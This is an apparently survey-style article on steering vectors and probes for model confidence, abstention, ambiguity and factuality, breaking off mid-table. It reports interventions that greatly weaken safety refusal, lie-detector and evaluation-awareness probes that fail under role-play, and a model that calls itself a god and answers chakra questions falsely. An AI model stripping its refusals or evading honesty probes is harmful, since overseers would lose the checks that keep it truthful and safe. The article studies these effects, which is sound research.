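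Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of 500 held-out questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. When the model answered, it was right 59.2% of the time with the low-confidence push and 53.7% of the time with the high-confidence push. The table converts these results into counts per 1,000 questions.

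| Push | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 335 | 198 | 137 |
| Towards high confidence | 930 | 499 | 431 |

Going from high to low confidence removes 595 answers, of which 294 are wrong and 301 are right. These are 68% of all the wrong answers and 60% of all the right ones. Withholding the same number at random would have removed 64% of each, so steering was only slightly better than chance at removing wrong answers rather than right ones. The cautious setting is therefore preferable only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth at least as much as gaining a right one.

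Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect on abstention to a change in confidence, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks, because the change in confidence is almost the same thing as the decision it should explain. They define that change as the shift in probability from the abstention option to the best answer, and the model picks whichever option has the highest probability.

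A benchmark that counts every abstention as truthful, as TruthfulQA does, can easily make this kind of caution look like truthfulness. Under that scoring, the model gets 57% when steered towards high confidence and 86% when steered towards low confidence. Reporting right, wrong and withheld answers separately avoids the problem.

If the goal is fewer false answers, steering should also be compared with the simpler policy of withholding the answers with the lowest token probabilities. In the four models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than class ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62–0.80 against 0.53–0.65. Token probabilities were less reliable in reasoning models, where class ratings did better in four of seven comparisons.

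## Whether caution is one direction or several

A model may decline to answer because it lacks the knowledge (abstention) or because an answer could cause harm (safety refusal). "I can't help with that" can mean either. If one direction controls both behaviours, an engineer who steers a model to admit ignorance more often will also make it refuse harmless requests more often. If the directions are separate, the engineer should be able to adjust one without changing the other.

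### Refusal and abstention in Llama 3.1 8B

Aaliyan (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B in *Two Refusals or One?*. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. The overlap at some layers is more than chance would produce, but it is small, since even at 0.183 the directions share only about 3% of their squared length.

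The behavioural evidence is more convincing. After an intervention that greatly weakened safety refusal, the model abstained on 88% of the questions where it should have, compared with 82% before, a difference that was not statistically significant. If both behaviours depended on the same direction, abstention should have fallen sharply, though the result can't rule out a small effect.

The abstention direction itself had much less effect. Removing it barely affected abstention, even though a linear probe sorted held-out abstention examples with 100% accuracy. A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can decode. The probe may detect something that accompanies the model's ignorance, such as the odd spelling of an invented name. It may also detect one copy of a signal while later layers use another, stored at a different token.

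This weakens the argument from the cosine similarities, which compare a direction that affects refusal with one that has little demonstrated influence on abstention. The low values could mean that the two mechanisms are separate, or that the second direction misses whatever controls abstention.

Aaliyan also checked whether the directions survive quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Directions from a 4-bit version had cosines of 0.994 (refusal) and 0.978 (abstention) with those from the 16-bit original. An engineer could therefore probably reuse a vector in a quantized copy of the model, although the strength of its effect might differ. Smaller checks on two other models, at the layer where the refusal direction was strongest, gave cosines of −0.039 for Qwen3-8B and 0.123 for Gemma 2 9B.

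### Why other comparisons find more overlap

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts from shared templates, such as a request for somebody's phone number. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unverifiable, one involves a real but sensitive target, and the other two are closely matched prompts that are fine to answer. The directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, in all six models tested.

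Gemma 2 9B is in both studies, with a cosine of 0.123 in one and 0.711 in the other, so the choice of model doesn't explain the gap. Results for Llama 3.1 8B also differ between studies. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines of 0.25–0.68 across three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and even the lowest of these is above Aaliyan's highest.

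The choice of examples probably matters most. Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which every model declined both problematic prompts and answered both harmless ones. Both of their vectors therefore contain the same decision to decline, along with the separate reason for it. They also report the overlap at the layer where it is greatest, which favours a high figure.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) also used templates, but kept pairs even when the model did not behave as intended. One pair consists of the questions "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" and "Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*?", the second of which is about an invented novel. If the model makes up an author for that novel, the pair still contributes to the vector, which then represents unfamiliar titles as much as abstention. In Qwen3-4B, the paper's directions for missing knowledge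 and for harmful requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.19.

Their study directly tests how much the examples matter. Vectors from the templates changed abstention more than vectors from unrelated datasets did, for each of the three causes of abstention they studied (the third is ambiguity). However, the test questions came from the same templates, which gave the template vectors an advantage.

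### Different directions, similar effects

Different directions can have much the same effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including responses to unsafe, incomplete and unsupported requests. Pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any one of the directions to Gemma 2 9B made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer.

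The refusals differed in style. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for questions that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't. However, steering strongly enough to make a model refuse nearly everything would hide any difference in the directions' refusal rates. Joad and colleagues found that most of the directions unrelated to safety reached near-total refusal more gradually as steering strength increased.

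Small overlaps between directions can matter because steering changes activations by large amounts. Itai and colleagues mostly used a strength of 16 with vectors of length 1. If two directions have a cosine of 0.19, steering that strongly along one also moves the activation by about 3 along the other. This may help explain why changes along their safety direction affected answers to questions of knowledge. In one example, Qwen did not recognise a fictional film character before the intervention, but afterwards it named an invented actress as having played her.

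Son and colleagues propose a two-step account that would reconcile many of these findings, in which a model's earlier layers determine whether it refuses and its last layers determine the reason. A probe trained on safety refusals detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy (chance is 50%). The shared part of the two directions promoted words such as "sorry". The difference between them separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about what is currently available.

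Abstention may have several parts. Lim and colleagues extracted one direction each from questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. The cosine similarities between these directions were only 0.24–0.57. A single shared direction captured 55–67% of their combined squared length, compared with 33% for three perpendicular directions. Adding the shared direction made the models abstain on 88–93% of trivia questions that they had previously answered.

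Steering along that shared direction did not make the models more truthful. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), the steered Llama replied that there was no record of any such person. Gemma 3 stated that neither man had children. Both replies count as abstentions because they reject the question's premise, but both are confident and false. In Qwen 3.5 9B, most of the abstentions that steering produced on the original three question sets still contained an attempted answer.

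Lim and colleagues also found that changing abstention can weaken safety refusal, so engineers who adjust one should test the other. But changing abstention doesn't always weaken refusal. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), the changes that training for each behaviour would make to Qwen3-4B's weights were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.03). After training for abstention, the model refused 98.4% of harmful requests, up from 93.8%, and no benign ones.

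### Recognising a name and admitting ignorance

In an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a more specific signal behind abstention. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into separate features, much as transcoders split a layer's computation.

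One feature responded to "Yellow Submarine" and another, the unknown-entity feature, to "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features distinguished Michael Jordan from "Michael Joordan". Adding the unknown-entity feature made the 2B chat model decline almost every question in a test set, but the added vector was very large, about twice the length of the activation itself. Preventing the model from writing along this direction greatly reduced how often it declined, which is better evidence that the model uses the signal. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which fits the weak result from removing Aaliyan's abstention direction.

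Itai and colleagues describe a related mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025. In that account, a model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities switch that default off. If those features respond to a name about which the model has no facts, the model makes up an answer, so familiarity and knowledge are different signals.

An informal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that a model can also represent a question as unanswerable without declining to answer it. By layer 15, a probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups). Yet the model abstained on 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions were almost unrelated to whether a question was answerable.

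The probe may have learned to recognise the type of question, because the answerable questions came from existing quizzes while the unanswerable ones included subjective and hypothetical questions. Another interpretation is that the model detects that it should decline but answers anyway. However, giving an opinion on a subjective question is not a hallucination. The experiment included no steering, and a 3-billion-parameter model labelled which replies were abstentions.

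### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara and colleagues' results suggest the reverse arrangement in Qwen3-4B, with certainty as the default. They gave the model certain and uncertain puzzles, then ranked its internal features by how selectively each responded to one kind and how strongly each pushed the model towards "is" or "might". Most of the push towards "might" came from features specific to uncertain puzzles, while the push towards "is" came almost entirely from features active in both kinds.

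Suppressing the top 20 certainty features left all the model's certain answers intact, whereas suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features removed its hedging. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that doubt is a "sparse override" of a confident default. The comparison is a little uneven, because removing 20 features from a large group has less effect than removing 20 from a small one. Still, the result gives a reason to question whether confidence and doubt are always opposite ends of one direction. In this model, an engineer could suppress doubt directly but might find no equivalent set of confidence features to suppress.

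This doesn't contradict the idea that declining is the default for unknown names, because the puzzles don't test memory. A model could handle the two kinds of uncertainty differently, and a steering vector derived from one might not work for the other.

### Two kinds of assertiveness?

Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, trained Llama 3.2 1B to predict human ratings of how assertive a text is. They used 645 texts from sources such as news comments and online debates. In the trained model's activations, the most assertive texts formed two clusters, one of emotional appeals and one of arguments from evidence.

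Removing the emotional vector made the model's ratings worse for most texts, including unassertive ones. Removing the logical vector mainly affected ratings of assertive texts that argued from evidence. If these two components are really separate, a vector made from assertive and unassertive writing could make a chatbot sound more emotional as well as more certain.

The evidence for the split is weak. Only 25 texts counted as highly assertive, so each cluster is based on few examples. Tsujimura and Tagade identified the clusters by eye on a t-SNE map, a two-dimensional plot designed to keep similar points together, and named them with the help of ChatGPT summaries. They describe the components as orthogonal, but t-SNE doesn't preserve angles, so separate clusters on the map can't establish this. They had expected to separate certainty from persuasion, but found that expressions of certainty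 had little influence on the ratings. The clusters may therefore be two styles of persuasion that aren't directly related to how sure a writer sounds.

The experiment also tests how a model rates the assertiveness of other people's text. A vector that changes those ratings does not necessarily change how assertively the model itself writes. Training the model on the ratings may also have created some of the structure found afterwards.

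### Doubt and backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models often express doubt while they work, and they sometimes switch approaches. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) studied both behaviours in small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning). GPT-4o labelled each part of the models' reasoning on 500 tasks. For each behaviour, the researchers subtracted the average activation over all the reasoning from the average over the passages with that label.

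On 50 new tasks, adding the uncertainty vector increased statements of doubt and subtracting it reduced them. The backtracking vector did the same for changes of approach. Venhoff and colleagues report that most of the behaviours they studied have distinct directions. But the averages used to compute the vectors include the labelled passages, so the vectors may partly encode stock phrases such as "wait". The results also show only how often each behaviour occurred, not whether the added doubt fell on incorrect steps.

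*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how likely a model is to write "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" straight after it proposes an answer. The probability was at least 50% in the middle of the working and about 2% or less after the final answer. A direction for confidence and one for commitment to an answer had an average cosine similarity of 0.028 in the layers examined, and at most 0.122. The confidence direction still changed the probability of backtracking, while the commitment direction had a weaker effect on confidence. As with refusal, nearly perpendicular directions can influence the same behaviour.

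The table brings together the behaviours that researchers have treated as caution, or as its opposite, including those from earlier experiments.

| Behaviour | Evidence for its own direction | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging an answer | The verbal uncertainty feature raised judged doubt in three models | Its examples mostly contrasted declined questions with flat answers |
| Giving a low confidence rating | Vectors made for ratings shift them, while features for "might" barely do | The vectors may encode suggested numbers |
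| Withholding an answer already chosen | A probe for commit-readiness predicted the decision far better than it predicted correctness | Steering evidence comes from one model and lacks a random control |
| Abstaining for lack of knowledge | Unknown-entity features control it in Gemma 2 2B | Son and colleagues found a large overlap with safety refusal |
| Refusing a harmful request | Weakening it left abstention about the same in Llama 3.1 8B | Lim and colleagues found that changing abstention also affects it |
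| Asking what an ambiguous question means | Cosines of 0.09 and 0.16 with the safety and knowledge directions in Qwen3-4B | Steering it also changes abstention on unknown entities |
| Sounding unassertive | Tsujimura and Tagade found two clusters at the assertive end | 25 highly assertive texts and a model trained to rate them |
| Voicing doubt while reasoning | Venhoff and colleagues raised and lowered it on new tasks | The vector may encode stock phrases |
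| Backtracking | Its vector changes how often models switch approach | A confidence direction changes it too |

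## Ambiguity directions, and training with a direction instead of steering

A model can have good reason to hedge even if it knows all the relevant facts. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has at least two right answers, 1967 and 2006, because two films share the title. Uncertainty that comes from the question itself, called aleatoric uncertainty, remains until somebody clarifies the question. Learning more facts can remove epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge.

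Itai and colleagues, who use the *Casino Royale* example, found that the directions for the two kinds overlap only slightly in Qwen3-4B. Steering towards ambiguity sometimes helped. In one example, the model was asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. It confidently answered 1940 without steering, but asked which bill the user meant when the ambiguity direction was added.

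Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tested whether such directions can make a model's confidence more accurate. They chose ambiguity over missing knowledge so that the same examples would work for any model. Models differ in which facts they lack, but an ambiguous sentence is ambiguous for all of them. They tested seven open models and give the most detail on the largest, Llama 3.3 70B.

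### Four kinds of ambiguity

The examples come from AMBIENT, a collection of ambiguous sentences with rewrites that each have only one meaning. Nikas and colleagues built a separate vector for each of the four most common kinds of ambiguity.

| Kind | Ambiguous sentence | One clarified version | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car. | I'm worried the cat was hit by a car. | 497 |
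| Lexical | John and Anna are married. | John and Anna are married to each other. | 244 |
| Scopal | The novel has not been banned in many schools. | There are many schools where the novel has not been banned. | 90 |
| Syntactic | There will be more interesting seminars. | There will be seminars that are more interesting. | 76 |

They put each sentence into a prompt that asks whether it is ambiguous, yes or no, and recorded the activations just after the final "Answer:". The vector is the average difference in activations between the ambiguous and clarified versions. The model is about to reply at that position, so the vector may partly encode a tendency to write "Yes".

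The selectivity score guards against this. It starts from the model's preference for calling a sentence ambiguous:

ψ = ln P(Yes) − ln P(No)

The steering effect on a sentence is ψ with the vector added minus ψ with it subtracted. Selectivity is the average effect on ambiguous sentences minus the average effect on clear ones.

Suppose that ψ is 2 for an ambiguous sentence with the vector added and −1 with it subtracted, an effect of 3. If the values for a clear sentence are −1 and −3, the effect is 2. Selectivity is the difference between the two effects, 1. A vector that only made "Yes" more likely, by the same amount for every sentence, would have a selectivity of 0. But effects of 10 and 9 would also give a selectivity of 1, so a vector with positive selectivity can still have a large effect on clear sentences.

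Nikas and colleagues steer at the layer with the highest selectivity, usually in the lower-middle part of the network. The vectors shifted judgments more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, though the researchers describe the effect as weak.

### Finding ambiguity in a clear question

One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about when the current Dalai Lama was born. Without steering, the model chose 1935, the right answer, found no ambiguity and rated its confidence at 5 out of 5. With the syntactic ambiguity vector added, it called the question slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title. It then invented a 15th Dalai Lama born in 1965, one of the wrong options. It still chose 1935, but its confidence fell to 4.

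Nikas and colleagues present this as a sign that the vector changes how the model judges ambiguity, and make no claim about the quality of the text. But as an attempt to improve confidence, the steering failed. The word "current" already made clear which Dalai Lama the question was about. Steering made the model less confident in a correct answer and led it to support the new doubt with a false statement. A reader who saw only the hedge might think the model had become more careful.

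### Steering and calibration

For multiple-choice questions, Nikas and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option, after rescaling the probabilities of the four options to add up to 1. Steering improved calibration for some models and datasets, but not reliably. They also steered with a sentiment direction, which had little effect, and with 20 random directions. The ambiguity direction beat most of the random directions in some settings, but not consistently across datasets or ways of measuring confidence.

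The settings that worked best also give reason to doubt what the vectors represent. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers chose the kind of vector and its strength by testing them on separate questions. The scopal vector worked best on the MMLU exam, the lexical one on TruthfulQA, and the syntactic one on AmbigQA, a set of open questions, many of them ambiguous. There is no obvious reason why a direction for the scope of words like "not" and "many" should help most on an exam. The best strength for all three was 200%, the highest they tried, which adds a vector twice as long as the average activation.

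A further problem for steering is that simple rescaling methods, such as isotonic regression, greatly reduced calibration error without changing any answers. The researchers also measured AUC-EURO, a score that is higher when confidence figures are both calibrated and useful for decisions. After rescaling, steering still improved this score in only one of the seven models, Llama 3.3 70B.

### DART: using the directions as a constraint

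Nikas and colleagues' second method, direction-aligned regularization for tuning (DART), uses no steering vector when the model runs. It fine-tunes the model on questions with known answers, using low-rank adapters like those in LoRRA, and penalises changes to the activations that lie outside the four ambiguity directions. The loss for each question is

L = (1 − p) × answer loss + p × ‖(I − P)(h − h₀)‖²

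Here p is the probability that the model gives the right answer, h₀ is the original model's activation at the chosen layer, and h is the activation of the model in training. P keeps the part of a change in activation that lies within the space of the ambiguity directions, and I − P keeps the rest. If activations had three numbers and the only ambiguity direction were (1, 0, 0), a change of (3, 1, 0) would have a penalty of 1 and a change of (1, 3, 0) a penalty of 9.

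When the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, the answer loss has a weight of 0.8, so training mostly teaches the answer. At a probability of 0.9, that weight falls to 0.1 and the penalty has most of the influence. Training therefore does little to make an already confident answer more certain, which should limit overconfidence regardless of which directions the penalty protects.

Nikas and colleagues compared DART with ordinary low-rank fine-tuning and with a version of DART that uses a random subspace of the same size. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA. F1 measures how well the words in the model's answers match those in the accepted answers.

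| Method | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUC-EURO (higher is better) | F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART, random subspace | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART, ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

DART has the lowest calibration error, but it improves answers less than ordinary fine-tuning does and is barely ahead on AUC-EURO. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, DART also has a lower calibration error than ordinary fine-tuning, with little change in accuracy. For TruthfulQA, the researchers reused the adapters trained on exam questions, so the improvement in calibration carried over to a different kind of question.

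The gains were generally smaller when the model stated its confidence as a number. For Llama 3.3 70B, DART improved AUC-EURO for stated confidence on MMLU but not on TruthfulQA. After either kind of fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B often failed to give both an answer and a confidence figure on AmbigQA. DART therefore mainly improves the probabilities behind an answer and has less effect on what the user reads.

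### How much the meaning of the directions explains

On AmbigQA, DART reduced calibration error by 0.453, and the version with a random subspace reduced it by 0.407, so an estimated 90% of the improvement doesn't depend on the ambiguity directions. The other 10% is still worth having, because it cuts the remaining error by a third, from 0.136 to 0.090. Nikas and colleagues found that DART did better than the average of 20 random subspaces on all three datasets, with both ways of measuring confidence.

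Even that advantage may have little to do with ambiguity. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers per activation, so four random directions allow almost no useful change at that layer. The ambiguity directions come from differences between real activations, and the later layers are more likely to respond to changes along them. Directions for sentiment, formality or difficulty could have the same advantage. The researchers tried a sentiment direction for steering but report no version of DART that uses one, which would be the most informative control. They acknowledge that DART's success doesn't show that they found a representation of ambiguity itself, and that they didn't compare ambiguity with uncertainty or difficulty.

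### CASAL: training on known and unknown facts

DART uses directions to limit what fine-tuning can change. CASAL (contrastive activation steering for amortized learning) instead trains a model to reproduce the effect of steering. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*. CASAL targets epistemic uncertainty and aims to make the model abstain.

The method first samples ten answers to each question. Questions with at least seven right answers count as known, and those with at least seven wrong answers count as unknown. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the question. CASAL then sets a target for each training question by moving its activation further towards its own group:

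- **Known question:** target = activation + α × (known mean − unknown mean)
- **Unknown question:** target = activation + α × (unknown mean − known mean)

With α = 1, these targets triple the distance between the two means. Training adjusts part of one layer until its output is close to the targets, and uses no loss on the words of the answer.

Unlike a fixed steering vector, the trained layer has to distinguish known questions from unknown ones and shift the activations accordingly. This may explain why, in Yang and colleagues' comparison, CASAL matched contrastive activation addition on unknown questions but did less damage on known ones.

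The table shows percentages before and after CASAL on held-out questions. The third dataset, WorldCuisines, asks a vision-language model about pictures of food.

| Test | Unknown questions answered wrongly | Known questions declined | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, web questions | 50.7 → 32.4 | 7.9 → 11.7 | 95.8 → 90.1 |
| PopQA | 74.4 → 23.4 | 18.2 → 19.1 | 91.1 → 84.3 |
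| WorldCuisines | 72.4 → 33.3 | 13.9 → 25.4 | 76.7 → 90.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that CASAL reduces hallucination without excessive refusals or a loss of general ability. Scores on general exams barely changed, but the model correctly answered fewer of the questions it knew. The refusal and accuracy figures add up to more than 100% in several cases, so accuracy presumably covers only the questions the model attempted. If so, the share of known TriviaQA questions it answered correctly fell from about 88% to 80%.

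CASAL's main advantage over other training methods is that it needs less computation and training data. It used about a thirtieth as much computation per token as low-rank fine-tuning, and with 640 training examples it did at least as well as the other methods did with 12,800. On the TriviaQA web questions, three standard methods reduced wrong answers to unknown questions to 33–35%, close to CASAL's 32%, but they declined more known questions (15–18%) than CASAL did.

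The evidence for transfer to new datasets is weaker. After training on TriviaQA, wrong answers to unknown questions in another dataset, EntityQA, reportedly fell from 50.7% to 11.7%, while accuracy on known questions stayed at 95.8%. But both starting figures match those for the TriviaQA web questions, and elsewhere the paper gives a starting accuracy of 88.6% for EntityQA. One set of figures may be a copying error, which would make the size of the drop uncertain.

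CASAL also leaves out questions that the model gets right four to six times out of ten. A hedged answer would be most useful on these questions, but CASAL's only two targets are answering and declining.

### Vector-steered policy optimization: training a style

*VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to generate material for reinforcement learning. Its method, vector-steered policy optimization, trains a model to give correct answers in a chosen style, such as confident or cautious.

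To build the confidence vector, they took correct solutions from Qwen3-4B and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each one in both styles. They kept 200 pairs in which both versions were still correct and differed clearly in tone. The two versions in each pair share a question and final answer, so this vector should be less affected by question difficulty than one built by comparing known with unknown facts.

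During training, the model attempts each question at several steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each attempt earns

reward = correctness + style weight × steering strength

and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose that the style weight is 1, positive steering means more confidence, and the first, third and fifth attempts are correct. The rewards are 0.7, −0.15, 1.0, 0.15 and 1.3, with an average of 0.6. All three correct attempts score above the average, and the most confident one scores highest. The update applies to the model without the vector, so the finished model needs no steering.

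The method helps when a model rarely writes in the desired style, because ordinary sampling then produces few examples to reward. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write expert-level explanations, a judge's score for expertise on MMLU-Pro rose from 26.3 to 64.3 out of 100, and accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.4%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the judge's score directly reached only 30.6 for expertise and 63.5% accuracy. Much of the gain in accuracy comes from training on correct answers, since a model that imitated Claude's solutions and then went through ordinary reinforcement learning reached 71.6%. Zhang and colleagues show a similar advantage for confident and cautious answers in a graph.

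The instructions for the cautious style require at least one expression of uncertainty "even if the question seems straightforward", so the hedging is not designed to track the model's chance of being wrong. In one example, the model had to find the option with an even number of strawberries and an odd number of apples. It counted correctly and found the only option that fitted, but still called it the "best-supported answer" and wrote that careful counting is worth double-checking. Hedging every answer doesn't help users decide what to check, and could lead them to verify many correct answers.

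The style reward also depends on the steering strength, not on the text. If the vector changed something other than confidence, the method would reward that change instead. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on the vector's quality as their main limitation.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that training would not reveal a poor vector. In its experiments, models trained on number sequences from a steered model shifted their own activations along the steering vector, usually within 1,000 training steps. This happened even when the vector was random. Since a model can learn a meaningless direction, learning a "confidence" vector is not evidence that the vector represents confidence.

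## How a direction's meaning changes during a conversation

Engineers usually extract a direction from short prompts, but they may then apply it throughout a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether a direction for factuality keeps its meaning during a conversation, working mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They found that false answers about the conversation's topic could move to the "factual" side, while true answers moved to the other side.

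### Fitting the direction and measuring a flip

The researchers used yes/no questions about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and about the model's identity. A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one to reverse its correct answer, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Without the reversed versions, a direction for "yes" could be mistaken for a direction for truth.

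They gave the model each question with the reply "Yes" and again with the reply "No", and recorded the activations at that one-word answer. A logistic regression then learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its output, φ, is higher for answers that look factual. The margin score adds up the differences over a set of questions:

margin = Σ [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

A case with two questions shows how the margin can change sign:

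| | φ(right answer) | φ(wrong answer) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A, before the conversation | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Question B, before the conversation | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Question A, after the conversation | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Question B, after the conversation | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The margin falls from 7 to −3, which means that wrong answers now score higher overall, although the direction still ranks the answers to question B correctly. The margin doesn't measure shifts that affect both answers equally. In one conversation, right and wrong answers both moved somewhat towards the false side, which would affect a lie detector with a fixed cut-off.

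### Opposite day

In the simplest test, a short script, the user announces that it is opposite day, and the model then answers two questions wrongly, for instance by agreeing that the Earth is larger than the sun. The announcement alone made right and wrong answers to other questions much harder to separate along the direction. After the two wrong answers, the right and wrong answers to other questions had swapped sides. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also flipped. Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise.

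The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 11.8% under the opposite-day prompt. The direction might therefore track the answer that suits the context, which in ordinary chat is usually the true one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the regression on ordinary and opposite-day versions of each question, labelling answers by their actual truth in both cases. The refitted direction still tracked the truth under the opposite-day prompt, and they used it in their later factuality experiments.

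### Conversations, arguments and stories

The researchers then replayed two long conversations to Gemma as though it had written the model's replies, which it had not. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some religious traditions) and eventually describes itself as a god. In both cases, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way, as this table of accuracy shows.

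| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers treat the claim that the model has no subjective experience as factual, though some would dispute it. The chakras conversation matters partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

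Several variations help to explain the flip:

- **The model's own replies.** The researchers put the user's side of the consciousness conversation to Gemma, with small changes to fit its responses. The result was similar.
- **An argument.** In a script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The factuality scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn.
- **Stories.** The model's reply to the user was a science-fiction story. One about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect. Another, about a language model with Gemma's name that becomes conscious, had more, but still much less than the conversations.
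- **A correction.** After the chakras conversation, the user reveals that it was an evaluation, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions recovered substantially but did not become positive.

The flip was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change.

### Steering at different points

These experiments read activations at the answer itself, which is too late to change it. So to test steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the last token before the answer, again using generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt. This direction predicts whether the answer is "Yes" or "No", and adding it should make "Yes" more likely for every question.

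With no conversation in the context, the vector did roughly that. It also pushed the model towards "Yes" on consciousness questions after the consciousness conversation. But after the chakras conversation, it pushed the model towards "No" on chakra questions. Testing the vector only on the consciousness conversation would not have revealed this.

The experiment doesn't show that steering towards truth can produce lies. "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, so the vector would not make the model more truthful even if it worked as intended. The paper also doesn't describe a control with random vectors.

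The direction may have kept its meaning despite the reversal, with later layers using it differently. After the chakras conversation, the model answered every chakra question wrongly. If it still represented the true answer but replied with the opposite, as on opposite day, then strengthening the signal for "the true answer is yes" would produce "No".

### A new role, or the wrong label?

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the model takes on the part the conversation gives it and its activations reflect what is true for that character. This fits both the swings during the argument and the weak effect of stories, which the model tells without playing a character in them. Role-play would also explain why another model's script works about as well as Gemma's own replies, and why one self-critical exchange reverses much of the shift.

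The direction may instead have always represented something that usually coincides with factuality, rather than factuality itself. The flip on opposite day is good evidence that this was true of the original direction. Refitting addressed the problem for one prompt, but the new direction could still depend on features of the two contexts used to fit it.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that a direction can depend strongly on the wording of the prompts used to find it. Directions for whether a model is being evaluated had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37 when they came from differently worded prompts. With the same wording and different test items, the similarity was 0.9995.

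Both explanations predict little change on generic facts, so the stability of those facts doesn't help to choose between them. A believer in chakras would still say that sound can't cross a vacuum, and Gemma still answered 95% of general questions correctly. The correction experiment is more informative because the generic margin fell after the self-critique, although accuracy stayed at 94.8%. The direction therefore can't simply track which answer the model would give. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that criticising itself may have made the model less confident.

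A better test is whether another direction still separates true from false answers while the model plays its role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this with 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so the prompt gave no clue to which was which. They tested the 2023 honesty direction and a new probe trained partly on questions the model was told to answer wrongly.

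The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones, so a score below 0.5 means false answers tend to rank higher. In the compliance test, the true answer breaks a formatting rule and the false one obeys it. For example, the model must put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]".

| Model | Honesty direction, separate prompts | Honesty direction, same persona | Honesty direction, compliance test | New probe, same persona |
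|---|---|---|---|---|
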